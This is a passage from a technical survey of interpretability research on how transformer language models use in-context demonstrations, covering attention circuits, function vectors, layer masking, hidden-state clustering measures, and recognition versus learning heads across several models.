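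The result for the last five layers shows only that the labels had finished collecting information by then. It doesn't show that the model had finished using the demonstrations, because the last token could still attend to the labels in every layer.

For the reading step, Wang and colleagues relied mainly on a correlation. In the deep layers, the label that received more attention from the last token tended to be the one the model predicted. The area under the ROC curve was near 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. The same correlation would appear if the model had already reached the answer "Positive" and attended to the matching label as a result. However, changing those attention weights does change the answers. When the researchers trained a multiplier for each label in each head and layer, using four extra examples per class, average accuracy rose from 51.9% to 68.6%. Because the multipliers covered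 every layer, this result doesn't show at what depth attention to the labels affects the answer.

A compression experiment is better evidence for the route. Wang and colleagues kept the hidden states of the labels and of formatting words such as "Review:" at every layer, and discarded the rest of the demonstrations. GPT-J's accuracy fell only from 56.8% to 55.6%, and it gave the same label as before in 89% of cases. With random words in place of the labels, accuracy was 31.5%. GPT2-XL's accuracy fell further, from 51.9% to 45.0%. The labels alone were not enough, because without the formatting the models tended to output common words such as "the". So in GPT-J nearly everything the last token needs from a review passes through the label and the formatting around it.

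Most of these experiments used labels whose meaning the model already knows. Wang and colleagues repeated the blocking test on sentiment with the arbitrary labels "A" and "B", using LLaMA 33B and eight demonstrations per class. The model reached 83% accuracy, and early blocking again disrupted its predictions most. The labels therefore seem to collect information from the demonstrations even when the model has to learn what they mean from the prompt.

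### Which links are enough

Showing that a link matters is easier than showing that a set of links is enough. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, attempted the harder job in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers. They used five tasks: copying a word, capitalizing it, naming a country's capital, putting a verb in the past tense and naming an athlete's sport. A shortened prompt, with an arrow standing in for the tab character they used, would be:

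```
France → Paris
Kenya → Nairobi
Peru →
```

To break the link from "Paris" to the final arrow, they didn't set its attention weight to zero. They ran the model on a second prompt, in which random words replaced all the countries and capitals but the separators and the number of tokens stayed the same. They then gave the final arrow the key and value from that second run. If *A* is the position of "Paris" and *B* the final arrow, the change is

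$$(k_A, v_A) \rightarrow (\tilde{k}_A, \tilde{v}_A) \quad \text{when } B \text{ attends to } A$$

in every head of every layer. "Nairobi" and all other tokens still receive the true key and value of "Paris", and *B* keeps its own query vector. An advantage over zeroing is that the final arrow can still detect that some answer stood in that place. If performance falls, the reason is probably the lost content and not a broken template.

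They used this tool to corrupt every link outside a chosen set and check whether the model could still do the task. They started with what they call the parallel circuit, which links each input to its own answer, each answer to the final arrow, and the query to the final arrow. "Kenya" and "Nairobi" can combine in this circuit, but they can't receive anything from "France" or "Paris". This is essentially the route that Wang and colleagues proposed, which summarizes each demonstration separately.

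The table below shows Gemma-2 2B's scores with ten demonstrations. The last column gives the accuracy of the circuit that Bakalova and colleagues selected for each task. These circuits add links between demonstrations for every task except copying.

| Task | Full model | Parallel circuit | Selected circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Past tense | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Athlete to sport | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
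| Capitalization | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| Country to capital | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.80 |

The parallel circuit keeps at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on the first three tasks and less than 60% on the last two. Adding links between demonstrations brings every task to at least 90% of full accuracy. With three demonstrations, the order of difficulty is similar, though the country circuit recovers slightly less, 0.79 out of 0.90.

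The two hard tasks need different attention links. For capitalization, letting each answer attend to earlier answers raises accuracy from 0.55 to 0.97, while links between the inputs have no effect. For naming a country's capital, links between the inputs raise accuracy from 0.41 to 0.81, while links between the answers raise it only to 0.61. Links between the inputs may help here because some country names are ambiguous. "Georgia" is also an American state and a first name, and the countries listed before it show which meaning is intended.

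Bakalova and colleagues call this exchange between demonstrations "contextualization" and the final arrow's collection of the results "aggregation". Contextualization limits how early the task recognition point can come. If information passes from "France" to "Kenya", then to "Nairobi", and then to the final arrow, it moves three times and needs at least three layers.

With ten demonstrations, the circuits selected in the 2B version of Gemma-2 also recovered at least 90% of full accuracy in the 9B and 27B versions. The parallel circuit alone did much better on capitals than it had in the 2B model, reaching 0.78 in the 9B model and 0.80 in the 27B model, compared with 0.90 and 0.89 for the full models. On capitalization it did worse, reaching only 0.16 and 0.34, while the full models were perfect. Larger models may recognize a country without information from the other demonstrations, but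 they evidently still need that information to determine whether the capital letter in a single "Mousse" is deliberate.

The route may differ in other prompts. In Gemma-2, corrupting all links to and from the separators inside the prompt did little harm. But *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) describes a head in layer 6 that copies information from earlier colons to the final colon. Removing this head sharply lowers accuracy. The eighth colon in a prompt follows seven complete demonstrations, so it holds the model's state from when it was about to answer the eighth input. By copying such states, the head could bring information about the task to the final colon without attending to the labels. The head finds the earlier colons because they are identical to the current token, so this route depends on a repeated template.

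### What travels along the links

Bakalova and colleagues tested what "Nairobi" contributes to the final arrow by selectively replacing the content of a link. When they replaced it with content from other correct pairs, such as "Panama → Panama City", the model remained accurate. The final arrow therefore uses something the words in the demonstrations have in common, not the particular words. When they used countries paired with the wrong capitals, the model failed, so the links carry the relation between input and output as well as the two categories.

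The athlete task was an exception, because the model kept more than 90% of its accuracy when athletes were paired with the wrong sports. For that task, it evidently needs only to identify the inputs as athletes and the answers as sports, which Pan and colleagues call task recognition. In the other four tasks, the model depends on the pairing, even though it had already learned the capitals and past tenses during training. Sensitivity to the pairing therefore doesn't prove that a model is learning a new mapping, since it may be using the pairs to choose among mappings it already has.

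Links between demonstrations matter more when some demonstrations are misleading. English verbs such as "put" don't change in the past tense, so "put → put" fits both the past-tense task and plain copying. With seven such verbs among ten demonstrations, the full model was still right 95% of the time, but the parallel circuit's accuracy fell to 56%, mostly because it copied the query. Adding links between neighbouring demonstrations raised the circuit's accuracy to 68%. Reaching 90% required further links, including some through the separators.

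Bakalova and colleagues then found that the exchange matters more for clear demonstrations of the past-tense task, such as "make → made", than for ambiguous ones, such as "put → put". When they gave the final arrow versions of the ambiguous demonstrations from a prompt with only ambiguous verbs, accuracy stayed at 0.90. It fell to 0.46 when they instead took the clear demonstrations from a prompt with only clear verbs. So a clear demonstration must be processed in the presence of the ambiguous verbs before it can override them.

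Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, explain much of this through attention weights. They work with function vectors, close relatives of task vectors. To build one, they find the attention heads whose output best restores the right answer in prompts with shuffled labels, and add up the outputs of those heads at the last token. They also extract a vector $v_i$ for each demonstration by letting the last token attend only to that demonstration and the query. The function vector for the whole prompt is then close to a weighted sum,

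$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

with one set of weights for all prompts of a task. In Gemma-2 2B, the average cosine similarity between the sum and the real vector is at least 0.925 (1 would mean the same direction). That sounds more impressive than it is, since vectors from the wrong prompts often reach 0.80 to 0.85. The individual vectors clearly share a good deal whatever the demonstrations are. But the sum also restores most of the function vector's effect when the researchers add it to a prompt without demonstrations, so it isn't merely a geometric coincidence.

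If demonstrations simply add up, contextualization can help in two ways. It can change what each demonstration contributes (its value), or how much attention the last token gives it (through the keys and the query vector). The researchers separated the two by running the model with and without links between demonstrations and mixing the results. Let $F(q, v)$ be the accuracy that a function vector restores, where *q* is 1 if the keys and query vector come from the run with those links and 0 otherwise, and *v* does the same for the values. The share due to attention is the average gain from switching *q* on:

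$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

They calculated this for six Gemma and Llama models on five ambiguous tasks, with several prompt lengths and arrangements. The attention share was at least 0.05 in 146 of 180 combinations, while the corresponding share for values was that high in only 56. In the past-tense task with ten demonstrations, contextualization raised the proportion of attention on demonstrations that went to the clear verbs from 32% to 61%. On five ordinary tasks, both shares were below 0.05 in 48 of 90 combinations.

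This preference for clear demonstrations is consistent with an earlier result of Bakalova and colleagues. Accuracy barely changed when they took unambiguous prompts and replaced the keys or the last token's query vector with ones from other prompts for the same task. Any valid demonstration will do when all are equally clear. In both cases, the last token doesn't attend mainly to the demonstration that most resembles the query, although we would expect it to if the model answered by analogy.

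### How high up the last token reads

Bakalova and colleagues also found that contextualization happens in the lower half of Gemma-2 2B, while most of the aggregation links are in the middle and upper layers. This seems to conflict with the masking plateaus. If the last token is still collecting information from the demonstrations in the upper layers, blocking its attention to them there should hurt performance.

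Some of the disagreement is about terminology. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the idea of deep reading, count the layers of GPT2-XL as "deep" from layer 25 of 48. A model that read the labels between layers 25 and 32 and then stopped would fit their description and would also tolerate a mask from two-thirds of the way up. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, which shares two authors with the Gemma-2 study, restates that study's finding as aggregation in the "middle layers".

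The detailed results for Gemma-2 2B also point to the middle layers. Bakalova and colleagues list the ten strongest function-vector heads for each of the five tasks, and the links each one uses. By a count of those lists, 38 of the 50 entries include a link from a demonstration's answer to the final arrow. Of these, 33 are at layers 12 to 17, from about the middle of the model to two-thirds of the way up. One is at layer 6 and four are at layers 19 to 24. The four late entries still need explaining, as do any weaker links that don't make the lists.

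The method is one possible explanation. The researchers corrupted the link from "Nairobi" to the final arrow in all 26 layers. The resulting damage shows that the link matters in at least one layer, but it may have no useful effect after layer 17. Their layer figures come from a separate procedure, run on prompts with three demonstrations. It uses gradients to estimate how much the loss would change if a head or link were corrupted, removes the least important ones and repeats. It stops before the loss or the error rate rises beyond a set limit. A late link that survives has a high estimated importance, but that doesn't show that the intact model needs it. By that stage the procedure has also removed many other heads, some of which might have been able to do the same job.

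The direct test would corrupt the links from the answers to the final arrow only from some layer upward, and vary that layer as the masking experiments do. None of these studies reports this test. The single-layer cuts in *All for One* come closest, but those prompts were sums without demonstrations. In the two layers that mattered there, the heads that didn't attend to the start-of-text marker mostly attended to one of the numbers.

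The results may also differ because the models and tasks do. Llama 3.1 may finish reading the demonstrations at an earlier layer than Gemma-2, or translating a sentence may require less from them than naming a capital. Nobody has settled this by running both methods on the same model and prompts. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* comes close, since it includes the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a task of translating single words from English to French. But it too cuts links in all layers, so it can't show at which layer the reading stops.

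The layers it does report are those where function vectors were added to prompts without demonstrations. In Gemma-2 2B, the researchers tried layers 0 to 9, on the grounds that such vectors work best in about the first third of a model and much less well after that. The heads that produce the function vector are mostly in higher layers, and the researchers add their combined output at a lower layer so that more of the network remains to process it. The range therefore doesn't show that the model has recognized the task by then. It also varied by model, extending to layer 22 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B.

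The choice of score may also matter. The pruning procedure tracks the loss, which improves whenever the right answer becomes more probable, while masking studies count correct answers or compare whole translations. A late link that raises the probability of "Lima" from 0.7 to 0.9 would therefore look important when measured by loss, but would not show up in the masking scores. Plotting the loss alongside accuracy on a masking curve would be an easy way to check this, but it remains untested here.

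The remaining explanation is that the late links are redundant. They may be real and active but bring the last token only information it already has. A study designed to answer a different question has at least partly tested this explanation.

### Copying the wrong answer late

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, wanted to know why language models imitate mistakes in their prompts. They gave models demonstrations with labels that were wrong in a consistent way. In their toy dataset, where the true categories are plant, sport and animal, such a prompt might run:

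```
tomato: sport
hockey: animal
garlic: sport
beet:
```

The output is "plant" if the model relies on its training and "sport" if it follows the prompt's pattern. Halawi and colleagues compared prompts like this with correctly labelled ones on 14 real classification datasets, using 1,000 prompts for each model and dataset and up to 40 demonstrations. In GPT-J with 40 demonstrations, wrong labels lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points, random labels by 15, and a half-and-half mixture of right and wrong labels by 12. (Accuracy here is calibrated, which corrects for a model's general bias toward certain labels.) On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the prompt's wrong label about twice as often as it did without demonstrations.

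The researchers used early decoding to find the layer at which the damage occurs. Up to what they call the critical layer, accuracy was similar with right and wrong labels. After that, it rose with right labels and fell with wrong ones. In GPT-J the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets, and in Llama 2 7B between layers 13 and 17. The older Llama's translation curves level off at about the same depth, but the two findings mean nearly opposite things, because in translation the model can stop reading the demonstrations at that depth, while here their labels begin to show in its answer.

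Halawi and colleagues then set the output of all attention heads above a chosen layer to zero. This removes more than layer-from context masking does, because it also blocks attention to the query.

| Model | Heads zeroed after layer | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 30 of 48 | 54.2 → 54.1 | 42.0 → 46.1 |
| GPT-J | 16 of 28 | 65.5 → 64.5 | 37.4 → 47.6 |
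| GPT-NeoX 20B | 32 of 44 | 61.7 → 60.9 | 45.2 → 44.4 |

With correct labels, removing all late attention lowered scores by about one point at most, which is less than the standard error. This is good evidence for the redundancy explanation, at least in classification with these three models.

With wrong labels, GPT-J gained ten points when late attention was removed, so late attention had been carrying some of the prompt's false pattern into the answer. The gap between right and wrong labels in GPT-J shrank from 28 points to 17, which means that three-fifths of the effect had already come in by layer 16. In GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models, removing late attention didn't help at all.

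To find the heads responsible, the researchers scored each one by how much it attends to the labels of demonstrations in the same class as the query, minus its average attention to the labels of the other classes:

$$PM = \sum_{i \in \text{same}} a_i - \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{i \in \text{other}} a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the attention from the query to the label of demonstration *i*, and *m* is the number of labels. When the query is "beet", a high-scoring head attends to the label "sport" after "tomato" and "garlic". Such heads begin to appear around the critical layer. Halawi and colleagues switched off the five heads in GPT-J with the highest scores on the toy dataset, about 1% of all its heads. Across the 14 real datasets, this closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with right and wrong labels, and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points when the labels were right. Switching off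 five random heads hardly narrowed the gap. Applying the output layer to the five high-scoring heads alone shows that they also directly raise the wrong label's score by 6.5 more than the right label's. For sets of random heads, this difference averages almost exactly zero.

Unlike the aggregation heads in Gemma-2, these heads attend more strongly to demonstrations that resemble the query. The difference probably comes from the task. With three labels and many demonstrations, the model can always copy the label of an earlier vegetable, but in the capitals task no earlier country has Lima as its capital. Definitions of induction heads also vary. In their work on recognition and learning heads, Yang and colleagues count a head as an induction head if it attends strongly to the labels, whether or not the classes match.

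Halawi and colleagues suspect that the copying happens late because it depends on whether each demonstration's label is correct, which the hidden states encode only after the critical layer. Late heads may copy correct labels too, but a correct label agrees with the answer the model would have given anyway. Late links to the demonstrations may be redundant only when the prompt is consistent with what the model learned in training, as it is in translation and the Gemma-2 tasks.

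A masking experiment on wrong labels would test this, but the result would depend on which answer counts as correct. If it is the true category, masking the demonstrations in the upper layers should raise accuracy above the unmasked level. The task recognition point would then appear very early, even though the model had not picked up the prompt's rule. If it is the answer that follows the rule ("sport" for "beet"), accuracy should keep rising as masking starts at later layers, for as long as the copying heads contribute, which in GPT-J would be well past layer 14.

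## Measuring task information in hidden states and attention heads

Masking, patching and switching off heads all change the model's computation. Other studies only measure what the hidden states or the outputs of attention heads contain at each layer. Like probes, these measurements can show that task information is present at a layer, but not that later layers use it or that the model has finished reading the demonstrations. A low reading also does not show that the information is absent, because each measure detects only one form of it. Depth estimates therefore depend on the measure as well as the model, and two measures can give estimates more than ten layers apart in the same model.

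### How prompts cluster by task

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, measured whether prompts for the same task have similar hidden states and prompts for different tasks have different ones. They used the hidden state of the final arrow, the usual source of task vectors. Let $h_{i,t}^{(\ell)}$ be that state after layer $\ell$ in the *i*-th of *N* prompts for task *t*, and let $\bar{h}_t^{(\ell)}$ be the mean over those prompts. The within-task variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

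$$\mathrm{var}_t^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lVert h_{i,t}^{(\ell)} - \bar{h}_t^{(\ell)} \big\rVert^2$$

Their measure, task-distance normalized variance (TDNV), compares this spread with the distance between the means of different tasks:

$$\mathrm{TDNV}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{t}\sum_{t' \neq t} \frac{\mathrm{var}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{var}_{t'}^{(\ell)}}{2\,\big\lVert \bar{h}_t^{(\ell)} - \bar{h}_{t'}^{(\ell)} \big\rVert^2}$$

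A low value means the clusters are tight and far apart. The formula sums over pairs of tasks and counts each pair twice, so five tasks give 20 terms. Jiang and colleagues treat a value of 1 as the point where variance equals distance, which suggests that they averaged the terms in practice.

Suppose that hidden states have only two entries, and that there are two tasks with two prompts each:

| Layer (invented) | Next letter | Upper case | Variance of each task | Squared distance between means | TDNV |
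|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (0, 0), (4, 0) | (2, 0), (6, 0) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Middle | (1, 0), (3, 0) | (11, 0), (13, 0) | 1 | 100 | 0.02 |
| Late | (1, 10), (3, −10) | (11, 10), (13, −10) | 101 | 100 | 2.02 |

In the early layer, each ordered pair contributes (4 + 4) / (2 × 4) = 1, so TDNV is 2. By the middle layer, the clusters are tighter and farther apart, which lowers TDNV. In the late layer, the second entry represents the query, with a value of 10 for one query and −10 for the other. This raises TDNV back to 2, even though the first entry still separates the tasks just as well as it did in the middle layer. A rise in TDNV can therefore mean that the hidden state has gained other information without losing any about the task.

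### The dip in the middle layers

The real experiments used two families of five tasks. The letter tasks were to copy a letter, capitalize it, or give the next letter, the previous letter, or the letter two places later. The list tasks were to give the first item, the last item, the first item capitalized, the last item capitalized, or the number of items. Each task had 100 prompts, each with 15 demonstrations. The main model was DeepSeek-Coder 7B, which Jiang and colleagues chose because it handles symbolic tasks well.

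TDNV fell through the lower layers to a minimum at an intermediate layer, then rose towards the output. Jiang and colleagues call the fall compression and the rise expansion. They found the same U-shaped curve for each family of tasks, for both together, and in models from the Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J series.

Task-vector accuracy rises until the layer where TDNV is lowest, then falls. Early-decoding accuracy is low up to that layer and climbs quickly afterwards, as the model begins to form the answer. A researcher can therefore use the hidden states alone to choose the layer for extracting a task vector, without trying the patch at every layer.

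The match with patching is good evidence that the hidden state at the TDNV minimum contains the task in a form the model can use. It is weaker evidence about when the model stops reading the demonstrations. A late patch fails because the arrow's hidden state already contains information from the source prompt's query, which is also the most likely reason TDNV rises. The minimum therefore marks the layer where the task is most cleanly separated from the query, and patching accuracy would fall as TDNV rose even if the model kept reading the demonstrations for another ten layers.

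This explanation holds only if the prompts for a task have different queries. If they all had the same query, the hidden states for the task would converge on a single answer near the output, and TDNV should fall there. Jiang and colleagues describe the query in the letter tasks as fixed, but elsewhere they average over different queries, so "fixed" presumably means that all five tasks share one set of queries.

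The U-shaped curve also appears in Mamba, a model without attention that carries information from token to token in a running state. Jiang and colleagues conclude that compression and expansion are not specific to transformers. Since the U-shape appears even without attention, it can't by itself locate where a transformer stops attending to the demonstrations.

### What tightens the clusters

Models learn compression during training. In Amber, an open 6.7-billion-parameter model with published training checkpoints, the TDNV curve was flat before training and gradually became U-shaped. Among Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, the larger ones had tighter clusters in the middle layers and scored higher, both with demonstrations and with a task vector. Even the largest of these is very small by current standards, so the trend may not continue in the same way in larger models.

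More demonstrations lowered TDNV at every layer. Jiang and colleagues explain this with a model of one simplified attention layer that averages over *K* independent demonstrations and the query. The expected hidden state after that layer is

$$\mathbb{E}[h(K)] = \frac{1}{K+1}\,\mathbb{E}[h(0)] + \frac{K}{K+1}\,\mathbb{E}[h(\infty)]$$

where $h(0)$ is the state without demonstrations and $h(\infty)$ the state with unlimited ones. With 15 demonstrations, the model's default behaviour keeps a weight of 1/16. The variance also shrinks in proportion to 1/*K*, and measurements in the real model roughly followed both predictions. Repeating the same demonstrations barely changed either TDNV or accuracy, as the theory's assumption of independence would suggest.

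Wrong demonstrations loosen the clusters. Accuracy held up until about 40% of the pairs were wrong and then dropped quickly, while TDNV rose steadily with the share of errors. An error late in the prompt was more harmful than an early one. Each error disturbed the hidden state most at the next demonstration's arrow, and the effect faded as correct pairs followed. When all the pairs were wrong, the U-shape disappeared.

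That last result helps show what TDNV measures. Four of the five letter tasks have lower-case letters as answers, so the set of possible answers can't distinguish copying a letter from giving the next one. The hidden states can separate those tasks only if they reflect how inputs pair with outputs. Sensitivity to this pairing counts as task learning in studies of classification, but as part of task recognition in the masking studies.

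### Where the peak falls in other models

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, applied a related measure to 12 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states for each of 12 word tasks, such as English to French or singular to plural, and used the averages as task vectors. For new prompts with 20 demonstrations, they calculated how much of the variation in the hidden states lay in the space that these vectors span. The share peaked between 0.41 and 0.71 in relative depth. A selection of the models shows the spread:

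| Model | Layers | Peak layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4-mini | 32 | 15 | 0.47 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32 | 16 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 32 | 18 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 22 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 20 | 0.71 |

The peak for Llama 3.1 is at the layer where Sia and colleagues' masking curve for French to English levels off. Every model had the same tasks and prompt format, so the differences in depth come from the models. But depth also depends on the task. When Yan and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 statements by an invented persona instead of word pairs, the hidden states separated the personas most clearly at layer 6.

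In the same data, a clear task signal is a poor guide to performance. For every model, the researchers could tell from the hidden state at the peak layer which of five tasks a prompt contained. They did no better than chance after one demonstration, but were right at least 97% of the time after four and every time after 20. Yet the models' own median accuracy across tasks was 0.74 for Qwen3 8B, 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.08 for Llama 3 8B. The two Llama scores are suspiciously low. An older and weaker Llama averaged 0.84 on Hendel and colleagues' simple tasks, so scoring only the first token may be at fault. Yan and colleagues call their evidence from pretrained models observational and leave causal tests to future work.

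*Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* measures the share of variance in the hidden states that lies along their single most variable direction. When Llama 3.2 1B classifies film reviews, demonstrations raise this share to about 60% in the middle-to-late layers, so the states become more concentrated where Jiang and colleagues saw them spread out. The difference probably comes from the number of possible answers. The reviews have only two, "positive" and "negative", so the late states need to differ along only one line, whereas the letter tasks have many.

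That study also tested whether the concentration matters by identifying heads that keep the hidden states within a task-related subspace and switching them off. This lowered average accuracy on six classification datasets from 71% to 55%, while switching off the same number of random heads lowered it to 67%. When the correct label never appeared in the demonstrations, switching off the identified heads lowered accuracy from 15% to 1%. These heads affect the answer, but the experiment doesn't show at which layer the model could have stopped reading the demonstrations.

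### Scoring heads by the words they favour

A hidden state accumulates the outputs of all earlier layers, so its contents don't show which component supplied them. In their study of recognition and learning heads, Yang and colleagues therefore compared each attention head's output at the last token with the vectors that the output layer uses to score the label words.

Let *a* be a head's output, $w_y$ the output layer's vector for label *y*, and *P* the projection onto the space that the label vectors span. If $y^{*}$ is the right label and there are *m* labels, the two scores are

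$$R = \lVert P a \rVert, \qquad L = \frac{1}{R}\cdot\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{y' \neq y^{*}} a \cdot (w_{y^{*}} - w_{y'})$$

An attention head's recognition score *R* is high if the head writes strongly into the space of label words, whichever label it favours. Its learning score *L* is high if the part of its output in that space favours the right label over the wrong ones.

As an invented example, take vectors with three entries, where "positive" is (1, 0, 0), "negative" is (0, 1, 0), and "positive" is the correct label. A head that writes (3, 3, 1) raises both labels equally, so *R* is about 4.2 and *L* is 0. A head that writes (1, 0, 4) puts little into the label space, but all of it favours "positive", so both scores are 1.

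Yang and colleagues calculated the scores for six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters: three from the Llama 3 series and one each from Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Yi. The seven datasets covered sentiment, subjectivity, question types and whether one sentence follows from another. Each prompt had eight demonstrations, and for most tests they selected the top-scoring 3% of heads.

To separate task recognition from task learning, the researchers recorded both accuracy and how often the model answered with any of the labels in the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, switching off the recognition heads cut the share of answers that were labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed too. Switching off the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of label answers by only about 10%, so the model still usually answered with a label but chose poorly among them.

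The researchers also tested the effect of removing heads when the prompt was altered. When they scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, which left no mapping to learn, removing the learning heads had little effect. When they swapped the labels so that good reviews were "negative", removing the learning heads raised accuracy on the true labels, presumably because those heads had picked up the false mapping. When they replaced the labels with digits, removing the recognition heads found with the original labels had little effect. The recognition heads therefore seem to depend on the kind of label, which makes them less general than their overlap across datasets suggests.

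Yang and colleagues also added the heads' outputs to prompts without demonstrations. Vectors from the recognition heads restored classification accuracy to about its level with demonstrations. Vectors from the learning heads helped less, except in the two Qwen models, where both kinds worked about equally well. When the task was to write film reviews with a given sentiment, which has no short list of labels, vectors from the learning heads gave better results in most models. These tests provide no evidence about the order of the heads, because the researchers added every vector at the same place, halfway up the model.

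### Why learning heads come first

In all six models, the strongest learning heads sit at lower layers on average than the strongest recognition heads:

| Model | Mean layer, learning heads | Mean layer, recognition heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 16.9 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.9 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 46.3 | 56.8 |
| Yi 34B | 36.6 | 47.2 |

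Yang and colleagues reply that this is puzzling only if learning has to build on recognition. By their definitions, a model can do either one first, because only the final scores determine the answer.

In support, they used early decoding to trace two gaps through the layers, the right label's lead over the wrong ones and the best label's lead over all other tokens. With *h* as the hidden state and *Y* as the set of labels, the gaps are

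$$g_{\text{learn}} = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{y' \neq y^{*}} h \cdot (w_{y^{*}} - w_{y'}), \qquad g_{\text{recog}} = \max_{y \in Y} h \cdot w_y - \max_{v \notin Y} h \cdot w_v$$

The learning gap started near zero and became positive after a few layers. The recognition gap was strongly negative at first and became positive only much later.

But the learning gap is more likely than the recognition gap to turn positive by chance. With two labels, a hidden state that contained no information would favour the right one about half the time. For the recognition gap to be positive, one of those labels has to outscore every other token in the vocabulary, more than 100,000 of them in Llama 3. So the recognition gap would probably cross zero later even if the model had identified the label set first. An early learning gap could also come from the query alone, because a warm review may push the hidden state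 towards "positive" without any demonstrations. Measuring the learning gap without demonstrations would show how much of it the demonstrations explain.

The scores for heads have a similar weakness, because doubling a head's output doubles its recognition score but leaves its learning score unchanged. If heads in later layers write longer vectors than heads in earlier layers, they'll rank higher for recognition whatever their function. The ablations show that the chosen heads matter, but dividing *R* by the length of the head's output would give a fairer test of where recognition takes place.

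A different decoding method gives the opposite order. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used a trained lens, which passes the hidden state through a learned linear map before applying the output layer. The map is trained for each layer to bring the decoded prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. This lens picks up some of the information that plain early decoding misses. On classification and multiple-choice questions with four demonstrations, the valid answers usually rose to the top ranks within the first half of the network, and the model chose between them later. Both this study and the one by Yang and colleagues used Llama 3 8B and the same film-review dataset, so the decoding method is a likely cause of the disagreement.

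A trained lens might also detect traces of the label set that the model doesn't use, so Gupta and colleagues added a patching test. They copied the last token's hidden state from a sentiment prompt into a multiple-choice prompt at the same layer. After an early patch, Pythia 6.9B still answered with one of the letters A to D. After a patch beyond the transition found with the lens, it answered "positive" or "negative". From that layer on, the last token's hidden state evidently determines the label set. If the multiple-choice prompt kept its four demonstrations, as in the main experiment, this held even though the upper layers could still attend to the letters in them.

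The layer order of the heads therefore doesn't contradict early task recognition as the masking studies use the term. To translate or give the next letter, a model has to identify the mapping. The heads that Yang and colleagues associate with the mapping are at about layer 17 in Llama 3.1, close to where the masking curves level off. These learning heads attend mostly to the query, so if they depend on the demonstrations, much of the information from the demonstrations must have reached the query or the last token in earlier layers.

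### A test for the late recognition heads

The late recognition heads attend to the labels in the demonstrations, but their role is still unclear. They may only turn a label set that the hidden state already represents into scores for output words. Or they may retrieve the label set from the demonstrations, in which case the model still needs the demonstrations at that depth.

Masking the context from a given layer onward could distinguish between these readings. The prompts would use arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" and change them from prompt to prompt, so the model could learn the labels only from the demonstrations. For each starting layer, the experiment would measure how often the model answers with any label from the prompt and, separately, how often it scores the right label above the wrong one.

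If the late heads only convert existing information into words, then with the mask starting at layer 18 of Llama 3.1, the model should still answer "foo" or "bar" about as often as it does without a mask. If they fetch the label set, the model should often answer with some other word until the mask is moved above most of the recognition heads, to around layer 26 or later. Repeating the test with "positive" and "negative" would show whether the late heads still need to read the label set when the labels are familiar.

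Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, provide partial evidence of where a model recognizes a task with arbitrary labels. They swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout prompts with 12 labelled sentences, which reverses the right answer. They then ran Qwen3 4B on the original prompt, replacing only the attention values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 of 36 with those from the swapped prompt. This reproduced 86% of the swap's effect on the model's preference between the labels. Switching off 20 of the heads that read these labels cut the odds in favour of the right answer by about half, while switching off random heads from the same layers made almost no difference.

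So with arbitrary labels, this model still uses the demonstrations well into its upper half, and masking them from layer 21 would probably seriously harm its performance. Other models may stop using them earlier. In Llama 3.2 3B, Gao and Gao changed a demonstration's sentence to one of the opposite class and patched the resulting keys and values at the label tokens. The patch had a clear effect in layers 7 to 20 of 28 and almost none above them. In both models, they measured the preference for one label over the other, which is the learning half of the proposed test. Their experiments don't cover the other half, which is whether the model would still answer with a label at all once the upper layers can't attend to the demonstrations.

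## Small transformers trained on known tasks

Nobody has a full list of the tasks in the training data of Llama or Qwen. When a hidden state separates translation from antonyms, researchers therefore can't say how many possible tasks the model had to distinguish, or how much confidence the prompt justified. If they train a small model from scratch on an invented set of tasks, they know every task, so they can calculate what an ideal observer would infer from a prompt and check whether a given layer encodes the same inference. They can also change the set of tasks, train again and see whether a separate recognition stage still forms.

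### Recognizing a chain or counting its transitions

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. In an invented example with states A and B, a "sticky" chain stays in its current state 90% of the time, and an "alternating" chain switches 90% of the time. Each chain is a task, and the sequence so far serves as the demonstrations.

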